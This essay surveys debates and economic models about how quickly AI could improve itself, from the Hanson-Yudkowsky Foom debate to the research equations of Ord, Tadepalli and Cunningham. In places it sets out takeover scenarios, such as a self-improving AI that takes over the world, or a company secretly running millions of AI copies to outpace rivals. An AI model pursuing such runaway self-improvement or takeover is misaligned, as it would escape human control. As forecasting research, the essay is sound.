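In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a sound effect that stands for a very rapid intelligence explosion. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) summarised the disputed scenario as an AI that builds a smarter AI, and so on, until one of them can take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

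Yudkowsky's main argument for a fast takeoff, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), is that an AI could use each improvement to itself to make further ones. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains at a roughly steady or accelerating pace, and human brains then accumulated knowledge at a roughly exponential pace or faster. In both cases, the process making the improvements stayed much the same, whereas an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. Yudkowsky expected this feedback loop either to die out quickly, because improvements stopped leading to more improvements, or to accelerate extremely fast. Progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

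A commenter called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could say that a hard takeoff might take an hour or a day but not six months, when he had also said that nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds people can follow are a small part of the range of possible speeds, just as the temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe. This would be a good reply if AI were equally likely to progress at any speed in that range. But Phil also pointed out that people would do all the early work on AI, perhaps for many years, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for parts even after that. This makes it more likely that AI would at least start out improving at something like a human pace.

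Yudkowsky also expected a jump because he thought that computers in 2008 already had far more power than anyone knew how to use for thinking, so a good enough theory of AI would suddenly make very fast thought possible. Since then, as Genewein and colleagues describe, AI has advanced mainly by using more computing power and data, so there is less reason to think that a large amount of computing power is going unused for lack of the right idea. A much more efficient algorithm could still cause a jump. Another commenter, luzr, suggested that the code of a working AI would be short and already well optimised, while its "mind" would be an enormous set of learned numbers that it could not easily understand. This is a fair description of today's neural networks. As luzr acknowledged, an AI that can't edit its own mind could still help to build a better one from scratch.

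Hanson wanted to know why nothing similar had happened before. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed.

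Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas would have saved the project, and thought that even a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a single AI, or a small team of them, to succeed where UberTool would fail.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions were nowhere near as important as the appearance of animal or human brains, and that what mattered was how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further. A better mouse helped Engelbart's team with a small part of its work but did not improve their brains. Hanson did not see why an AI's early successes should give it a bigger cumulative advantage than a human team would get from its own. Their underlying disagreement was about where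 improvements come from. A lead can grow without outside help if most improvements come from the system's own reasoning, but a project that isolates itself will fall behind if most come from elsewhere.

Hanson also argued that the best competitor is likely to get further ahead of the others when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one success provides the resources for the next. The gap is likely to be smaller when information leaks, or when competitors follow the same standards or buy parts from each other. In an extreme case from early life on Earth, our form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Farming and industry spread much more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to better access to other people's information. He expected AI to develop similarly, with many firms trading components and ideas. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard for AIs with very different designs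 to use each other's components.

Their disagreement was partly about groups. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that if thinking worked better when split among several brains, evolution would have given us "four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other". A commenter replied that evolution had no gradual route to a four-headed animal, so the absence of one is not evidence about how well it would think. Separate brains also have advantages that extra heads lack, such as being able to gather information in different places. But splitting up the thinking does have a drawback, as Yudkowsky's joke suggests, because people have to put their thoughts into words to share them.

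The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be simulations of particular human brains. Scott Alexander noted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain simulation. He regards Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as Hanson's successor in arguing for a gradual takeoff. The case for gradual progress doesn't depend on simulated brains, because firms can trade software and ideas whatever kind of AI they build.

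### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, by his figure, and our ancestors separated from theirs only a few million years ago. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on us. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a small addition makes a mind vastly more powerful. If AI has a similar threshold, a system could go from unremarkable to overwhelming after a fairly small improvement. He considered this weak evidence, because several million years is long enough for a good deal of new machinery to evolve.

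The argument depends on what the change in our ancestors' brains did. It may have made each human much better at solving problems, in which case a small improvement to an AI could have an equally large effect. Or it may have let humans learn from one another well enough for knowledge to build up over generations. A person who grew up alone would not invent even the spear. If accumulated culture explains most of our power, comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain is misleading, and AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of what the change gave us. According to Yudkowsky's outline in *New report* (2013), one of the main problems in his later report on the economics of an intelligence explosion is how much of our power came from individual intelligence and how much from the accumulation of knowledge.

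Bostrom combines the two explanations in *Superintelligence*. He attributes human dominance to brains with slightly more faculties than those of other animals, which allowed people to transmit culture more efficiently. He also cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 900 years in farming societies, and every six years in industrial ones. Late Stone Age hunter-gatherers had much the same brains as people today, so brains alone can't explain the later acceleration.

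A defender of the threshold could reply that hunter-gatherers had already spread to almost every part of the world, which chimpanzees never did, and that culture accumulated slowly because there were few people and no writing. An AI would start with all of recorded culture. If today's systems are good at absorbing what people know but poor at adding to it, a small improvement in the second ability could have large effects almost at once.

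Christiano replies in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select for the ability to produce technology. It favoured whatever helped individuals to reproduce, and early humans gained little by teaching others, however much their groups benefited. Once brains had grown for other reasons, technology appeared abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system more useful than the last, so AI should pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

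In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo tested this reply by asking why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is that evolution failed to select for cultural skills even though they would have been useful, which is the explanation Christiano's argument depends on. Language requires both a speaker and a listener, for example, so the first animal with a talent for it would have gained little. Ngo gave 40 per cent to the possibility that culture becomes useful only after other abilities reach a certain level. If people copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong, but at 95 per cent it passes through about twenty. He gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve quickly.

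A commenter pointed out that some skills are harder to teach than others. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so even if each skill becomes teachable quite suddenly, the number of teachable skills could rise gradually. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano with an analogy. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra will learn it unusually fast because of the mathematics they already know. Their progress in algebra looks abrupt only because they weren't studying it before.

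Ngo also doubted that AI developers would always pursue the simplest and most powerful improvements, giving this a 30 per cent chance. They might spend years looking in the wrong direction and then catch up very quickly. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he was unsure that these were the right questions. He added that Christiano's "gradual" takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view implies.

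### Why haven't organisations exploded?

If a group can be intelligent, the argument for an intelligence explosion seems to apply to companies too. Sebastian Benthall, whose essay on organisations gwern and Muehlhauser disputed, made this point against people who worry about AI. He argued that many organisations are already more capable than individuals and work hard to become more so by buying computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. Katja Grace, who wrote the reading guides to Bostrom's book, noted that the usual arguments for an explosion don't depend on the intelligence being software. She said that anyone who expects an explosion from AI but not from Walmart needs to explain the difference, though she thought such explanations were not hard to find.

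The most convincing explanation is that a company can improve its tools and procedures but can't do much to improve its employees' brains. It can buy an engineer a faster computer, but it can't make her think twice as fast or copy her. Companies also make less profit per employee as they get larger, according to a study of more than 23,000 public companies by Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, described in a magazine article that gwern quoted on the lifespan of companies.

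The strength of the feedback matters too. Programmers who work on a code editor often use it to write the next version, so they benefit from their own improvements, but only a little. Suppose that every ten improvements lead to nine more, those nine lead to about eight, and so on. The total will reach about a hundred, including the original ten, and then progress will stop unless new ideas come from outside. If every ten improvements led to eleven more, progress would never stop. The two cases would look much alike at first, so observers could not tell from early, steady progress which one a company or an AI project was in.

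Benthall's objection works well against the claim that anything more intelligent than a person will undergo an intelligence explosion. It is weaker when applied to an organisation of AI systems, which could improve its members as well as their tools. If the whole economy counts as one organisation, Hanson's doubling times suggest that it did explode, although over thousands of years.

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He also argued that a mind is only as capable as its circumstances allow, since very few people with exceptionally high IQs achieve anything exceptional. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and if people do build one, it will be the work of a whole civilisation. That civilisation already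 improves itself, since science produces better tools for doing science. Yet Chollet thought that scientific progress had been roughly linear despite a huge increase in effort. He attributed this to problems getting harder as a field advances and to researchers finding it harder to keep up with one another.

Yudkowsky published a reply nine days later. He argued that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so we can learn little about a much greater mind from the careers of people with high IQs. Chimpanzees raised within human civilisation do not become scientists. He also argued that science is not the kind of self-improvement loop he had in mind, because scientists' brains have stayed the same while their tools have improved.

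Chollet seems to be right that a good brain needs a civilisation around it, but Yudkowsky also seems to be right that no civilisation is possible without good enough brains. The pace of takeoff depends on whether the quality of minds or the state of the civilisation around them is holding back progress when AI reaches human level. An AI would have civilisation's knowledge from the start, so better minds might make a large difference quickly. They would make less difference if the main obstacle is the time needed to run experiments or build equipment.

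Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as a case in which accumulated human knowledge turned out not to matter much. In 2017 the program started with only the rules of Go, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. People had studied the game for well over two thousand years. But the result of a Go game is certain and available as soon as the game ends, and a program can play millions of games. Researchers rarely get such clear results. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement might stall or go wrong unless new systems can be evaluated as quickly as they are created, and they consider this problem unsolved.

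### Takeoff without a single mind

Other writers accept that AI might improve itself but doubt that a single mind would do it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described one alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some services would help develop new ones. Together, they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, but no system among them would have long-term goals of its own or rewrite itself.

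Drexler's proposal does without a single mind, but it still has a feedback loop in which progress could become very fast as services took over more of AI research. The main objection is that customers may prefer one system that handles a whole project to dozens that someone has to coordinate. A business launching a product, for example, might get better results from an AI that remembers every earlier decision and acts without waiting for instructions. If so, competition would push developers towards the kind of agent that Drexler thought they didn't need.

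In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas call the idea of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one person could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

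Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem, and combine their answers. The copies could do the same with their own parts, and the group could disband when the work was done. They also cite debates in the written reasoning of individual AI models as evidence that good thinking is social.

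The history Evans and colleagues give usefully corrects stories about lone geniuses, but it doesn't justify "almost certainly". Social organisation could have driven the earlier leaps because nobody could redesign a brain, whereas AI developers can redesign their systems. Better brains and bigger groups may also have developed together, since larger groups would have favoured animals that could keep track of more relationships. If a single model can hold a debate with itself, it can have some of the advantages of a society. Evans and colleagues say little about speed, and their suggestion that the explosion has in some sense already begun is compatible with a takeoff lasting two years or two centuries.

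Genewein and colleagues are less certain. They treat groups of AI agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with greater scale, new kinds of AI and recursive improvement, and expect the routes to reinforce each other. Groups of agents could be fully automated corporations with goals distinct from those of their members. They could also be markets in which agents buy and sell services, as in Drexler's proposal, and no participant understands the whole. Genewein and colleagues hypothesise that a group's performance might rise at least in proportion to its size and the amount of interaction within it. They also distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement and compare them with processes in human history.

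| Kind of improvement | What gets better | Human parallel | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Code, chips and the design of AI systems | Biological evolution | An AI finds a more efficient way to train its successor |
| Memetic | Reusable knowledge, such as proofs, software and training data | Culture | A program learns from games it played against itself |
| Cooperative | The division of labour in a group | Specialisation | Specialised agents save computing power, which pays for more agents |

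Cooperative improvement can come from specialisation as well as from adding members to a group. A group with fixed resources eventually loses more to coordination than it gains from size. But if specialisation saves resources, the group can use them to support more members and new specialities. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt and farm to stay alive. They think it is unclear how much this will matter for AI, since today's agents gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

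Redesigning code is closest to what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. In Chollet's account, civilisation improves itself through knowledge, and in Hanson's, the economy improves itself through trade and specialisation. Human brains have changed very little since the Stone Age, so most human progress since then has come from culture and specialisation. AI systems might improve in all three ways at once, and evidence that culture and specialisation work slowly in human societies doesn't show that the combination would be slow.

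AI could also keep advancing after individual systems stop improving. Today's models learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form important new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and think it could leave individual systems stuck near human level. They argue that faster hardware, more copies and better organisation could still take groups of AIs far beyond that level. As with the ten thousand average physicists, this is more plausible for work that a group can divide up and check than for work that requires new concepts.

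### What survives without the individual premise

Good's argument still works if it compares groups of AI systems with groups of people. The important threshold is then the point at which a collection of AI systems becomes better at AI research than existing laboratories and companies. AI might reach that point before any single system could outthink the best human researcher, because many good but unexceptional systems might be enough. It might also reach it later, if the systems coordinate badly or if progress depends on a few rare insights. The rest of the argument still requires the systems to quickly find improvements that lead to further improvements.

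Yudkowsky's feedback argument also holds for groups, since the loop can run through many minds as well as one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The comparison with chimpanzees does change, because the sudden gain might come from how well AI systems learn from each other. If a small improvement in reliability let them build on each other's work over hundreds of steps instead of ten, a group could become much more capable while its individual members hardly changed. Tests of individual systems might not detect this kind of fast takeoff.

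Yudkowsky's idea of a single winner loses some support, but less than one might expect. Hanson expected many winners because information leaks out and independent firms trade with each other. These reasons have little to do with how many minds each firm contains. A company could run ten million copies of one AI, keep all their discoveries secret, and use them only to improve its own systems, which would make it both a collective in Bostrom's sense and an UberTool in Hanson's.

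## Growth models: copies, speed and quality

Bostrom models the pace of a takeoff as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, but this ratio doesn't specify how the two quantities change as AI improves. Suppose an AI supplies all the effort that goes into improving it, in proportion to its own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows, although the AI keeps getting more intelligent. The ratio also treats all effort as a single quantity, so it can't be used to work out whether a thousand more researchers are worth as much as one who thinks a thousand times faster.

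### The research equation

Economists who study innovation have an equation that separates these things. Charles Jones published the basic version in 1995 to describe human research, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers have applied it to AI. With thinking speed added as a separate term, it is:

$$g = k\,s\,N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

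- $A$ is the level of AI software. One way to measure it is by efficiency: when $A$ doubles, the same job takes half as much computation.
- $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, for example 50 per cent a year.
- $N$ is the number of copies doing research at the same time.
- $s$ is how fast each copy works, compared with a person.
- $\lambda$, the parallelisation exponent, is how much output grows with the number of copies. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or lose time to coordination, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect.
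- $\beta$, the difficulty exponent, is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect. At $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate by 38 per cent unless research effort goes up.
- $k$ is a constant for everything else, such as the productivity of a typical researcher.

In Bostrom's terms, $sN^{\lambda}$ is roughly the optimisation power and $A^{\beta}$ the recalcitrance.

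Speed has no exponent because a team that works twice as fast does two years of research in one year, and still finishes each result before starting the work that depends on it. Copies working in parallel, by contrast, can't build on results that nobody has yet. Treating speed this way assumes, unrealistically, that everything else the researchers need, including their experiments, speeds up too.

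### Copies against speed

Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda = 0.5$. Running a hundred times as many copies then speeds up research tenfold, since the square root of 100 is 10. Making the existing copies a hundred times faster speeds it up a hundredfold. A developer would need ten thousand times as many copies to get the same speedup without making them faster.

This changes the earlier comparison between ten million human-level copies and one mind running a thousand times faster. The copies put in ten thousand times as many person-years, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ they would produce only about three times as much research. Nobody knows whether one exponent holds from a single researcher to ten million. But it is easier to add copies than speed. A hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies, but they can't make one copy think a hundred times faster if each step of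 its reasoning depends on the one before.

The second example adds feedback. If computing power is fixed, better software lets the same chips run more copies, so $N$ grows in proportion to $A$. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Developers could instead use the gains to run the same number of copies faster. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$, and growth accelerates whenever $\beta$ is below 1. The table shows what happens when $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.7$.

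| | Gains spent on copies | Gains spent on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate is proportional to | $A^{-0.2}$ | $A^{0.3}$ |
| Effect on the growth rate when $A$ doubles | Falls by 13% | Rises by 23% |
| Time for the eleventh doubling, if the first takes a year | Four years | Six and a half weeks |

The software and the difficulty of the research are the same in both columns. With these numbers, growth slows down over time if the gains go into running more copies, and keeps accelerating if they go into faster thinking. If a developer split each gain evenly, so that copies and speed both grew with the square root of $A$, the exponent would be 0.05 and growth would barely accelerate.

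Ord points out that in a model of this kind, the AI gets cheaper to run, so there are more copies of it, but it never gets smarter. He calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also work on making the AI more intelligent.

### How long each cycle takes

In the speed column, each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years and four months, at which point $A$ would be infinite. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a similar process in 1985. If AIs took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years.

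Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects capability to reach infinity in a finite time. A model can be useful for a while and then stop fitting, as exponential models of animal populations do when food runs short. But he thinks the usual equations make this kind of growth look too easy, because they treat improvement as continuous. An AI has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that if it can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, no matter how much each cycle adds. If the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, even small improvements will make capability infinite in a finite time.

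Some cycles take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own prompts and tools, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly climb from its present rate to a much faster exponential rate, stay there for a time, and then level off. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

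Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, had already considered the delay from training a model from scratch, which takes months. They thought there were ways around it, since more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. Ord agrees that this could work for a while but expects training times to reach a lower limit.

### Where better judgement fits

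The equation has no separate term for the quality of a mind, as distinct from its speed or the number of copies. Modellers usually handle this by counting one good researcher as several ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is the same problem as that of the ten thousand average physicists, and using the equation this way assumes an answer to it.

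Better judgement could affect several parts of the equation. If it means choosing better experiments, it raises $k$, which makes research faster by a fixed factor but doesn't change whether growth accelerates. If it stops copies from repeating each other's work, it raises $\lambda$. If it helps researchers find new approaches as old ones run out, it lowers $\beta$. In the example above, cutting $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.4 would make growth accelerate even if all the gains went into more copies.

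Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest an exchange rate between a model's quality and the number of copies. They measure quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Older studies imply that one extra point on the index is worth about 16 to 35 per cent more copies. The studies used different tasks and model generations, so the figure is rough. It also assumes that enough copies can always make up for a worse model.

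Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Both descriptions are correct, and nobody has shown that either is the natural way to measure chess ability, let alone intelligence.

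Tadepalli avoids a single scale by dividing AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it produces on them with a given amount of computing power. Total research output $R$ then has two upper limits:

$$R \le L+X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers, $X$ is the amount of AI labour in researcher-equivalents, and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter $\sigma$, here between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others.

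If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, research eventually hits the second limit, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. If no task can substitute for another ($\sigma = 0$), research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, however many copies there are. At Tadepalli's main estimate of $\sigma = 0.61$, the maximum is about 370 times. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, research hits the first limit, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. Accelerating growth therefore needs both kinds of improvement. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient one, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

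Present-day agents seem to have this problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. In one test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results came from a single run on one task, but they are consistent with the idea that more attempts can't replace what the people contributed.

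### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more computing power for the tests. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of thinking and five of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think a hundred times faster, the thinking takes a few hours, but the project still takes just over five weeks, so the pace of research slightly less than doubles. Adding copies of the researchers runs into the same limit, because all the copies have to share the same chips.

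The loss is smaller if researchers can use the extra thinking to design better experiments and run fewer of them. Economists express this as how easily thinking can substitute for computing power. If thinking and experiments each had an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking with no extra experiments would speed up research tenfold. If research needed them in fixed proportions, the same increase would not speed it up.

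Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can substitute for computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in their relative prices. Their estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One unknown is whether experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. If tests on small models are a reliable guide to large ones, better software lets the same chips run a growing number of useful experiments, which is one of the workarounds Eth and Davidson had in mind. If only tests near full size are informative, the bottleneck gets worse as models grow. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

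Some software improvements may also be worth little without bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs to find the sources of past gains. They could account for a roughly 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. Cunningham and colleagues show that in an extreme case of this dependence on scale, a fixed supply of computing power would eventually halt progress, however good the algorithms became. They add that researchers may have found mainly improvements that help large models because they were building ever larger models. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for improvements that work on small models.

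### Estimates of the returns to research

Most published estimates are for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, because past data can't easily separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If developers use all their efficiency gains to run more copies, growth accelerates when the ratio is above 1.

Eth and Davidson argued that the returns could well be high enough. Tadepalli compares their range with other figures, including estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and Davidson and Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

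| Source | Based on | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in different domains | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

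Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. The required ratio is lower if developers can use their gains to increase speed. Growth then accelerates if $\beta$ is below 1, or equivalently if the ratio is greater than $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, every central estimate in the table would meet this condition. The estimates alone therefore can't show whether growth would accelerate, which also depends on how much of the gain can go into faster thinking and whether experiments can keep up.

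Tadepalli's figure comes from comparing the growth in AI efficiency, a factor of about 2.5 a year, with the growth in leading companies' research staff, a factor of about 2.4. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This length has grown so quickly that the capability condition looks easier to meet, with an estimate of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold, and the share of simulations with an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

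Davidson and Houlden estimated how far a software explosion would go, using a model that includes the initial boost from automating research, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, and the distance to the limits of what software can do. They guess that it would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same time.

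### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a one-point gain on the Epoch index speeds up research enough to produce at least one more point. If it does, progress can accelerate without more people or chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same kind of threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic, and finds that AI could cross it before anyone noticed progress speeding up.

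Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually gives 1 per cent more efficiency. Judging by past data, 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Research effort therefore has to rise by about 15 per cent to add a whole point, and a one-point gain in AI has to raise effort by at least that much.

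Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

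This conclusion is quite sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If the other numbers stay the same, this lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, because companies use far more AI in their own research, which would raise the threshold. The 9 per cent is also an average. If engineers were only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen, the last eight points would have averaged about 15 per cent each. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

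### Chips and money

All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill also consider what happens if the supply isn't fixed. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own algorithms and data. In the second type, it also designs better chips, and in the third and broadest, AI and robots build the chip factories as well. A company could start a software explosion with computers it already owns, whereas the broadest type would involve much of the industrial economy and would probably start more slowly.

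These loops can reinforce each other. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for growth to accelerate in a network of such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In their version, growth accelerates if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through revenue, chips and data had a combined strength of 0.4, the total of 1.1 would be enough, though neither part would be enough alone. Money from customers could therefore fund the experiments that faster thinking can't supply, but only as fast as companies can build the data centres.

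### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that accelerating growth is unlikely to last. He disputes the claim that AI would improve itself at an increasing rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the evidence so far is against it.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, as falling research productivity in many fields suggests. In the research equation, this is a positive $\beta$, and growth can still accelerate if $\lambda$ is larger or if developers can put enough of their gains into speed. Past industries are an imperfect guide because better seeds and transistors did not turn into more researchers. But this reply depends on the parameter values, and the published estimates are too uncertain for either side to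 rely on.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because the slowest part of a process can hold back the whole even if most parts improve rapidly. If half of a system's computation goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't, eliminating the first half would only double the system's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part holding it back. Eth and Davidson's workarounds would ease some bottlenecks, but the next one may be harder to get round.

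Another objection is that physical limits must eventually end the growth. Ord agrees, and lists several that an AI might reach, from the best possible silicon chip to a lack of training data on skills that nobody has written down. The reply is that a limit could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, so accelerating growth would be brief but still cover a very large range of ability. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and expect it to flatten into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

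Thorstad's last objection is that performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in rating. Ord's point about logarithms weakens this objection, because the same gains look exponential when measured by the odds of winning. But if an AI's value to research depends on something like the rating, each step forward will still require several times as much computing power as the last.

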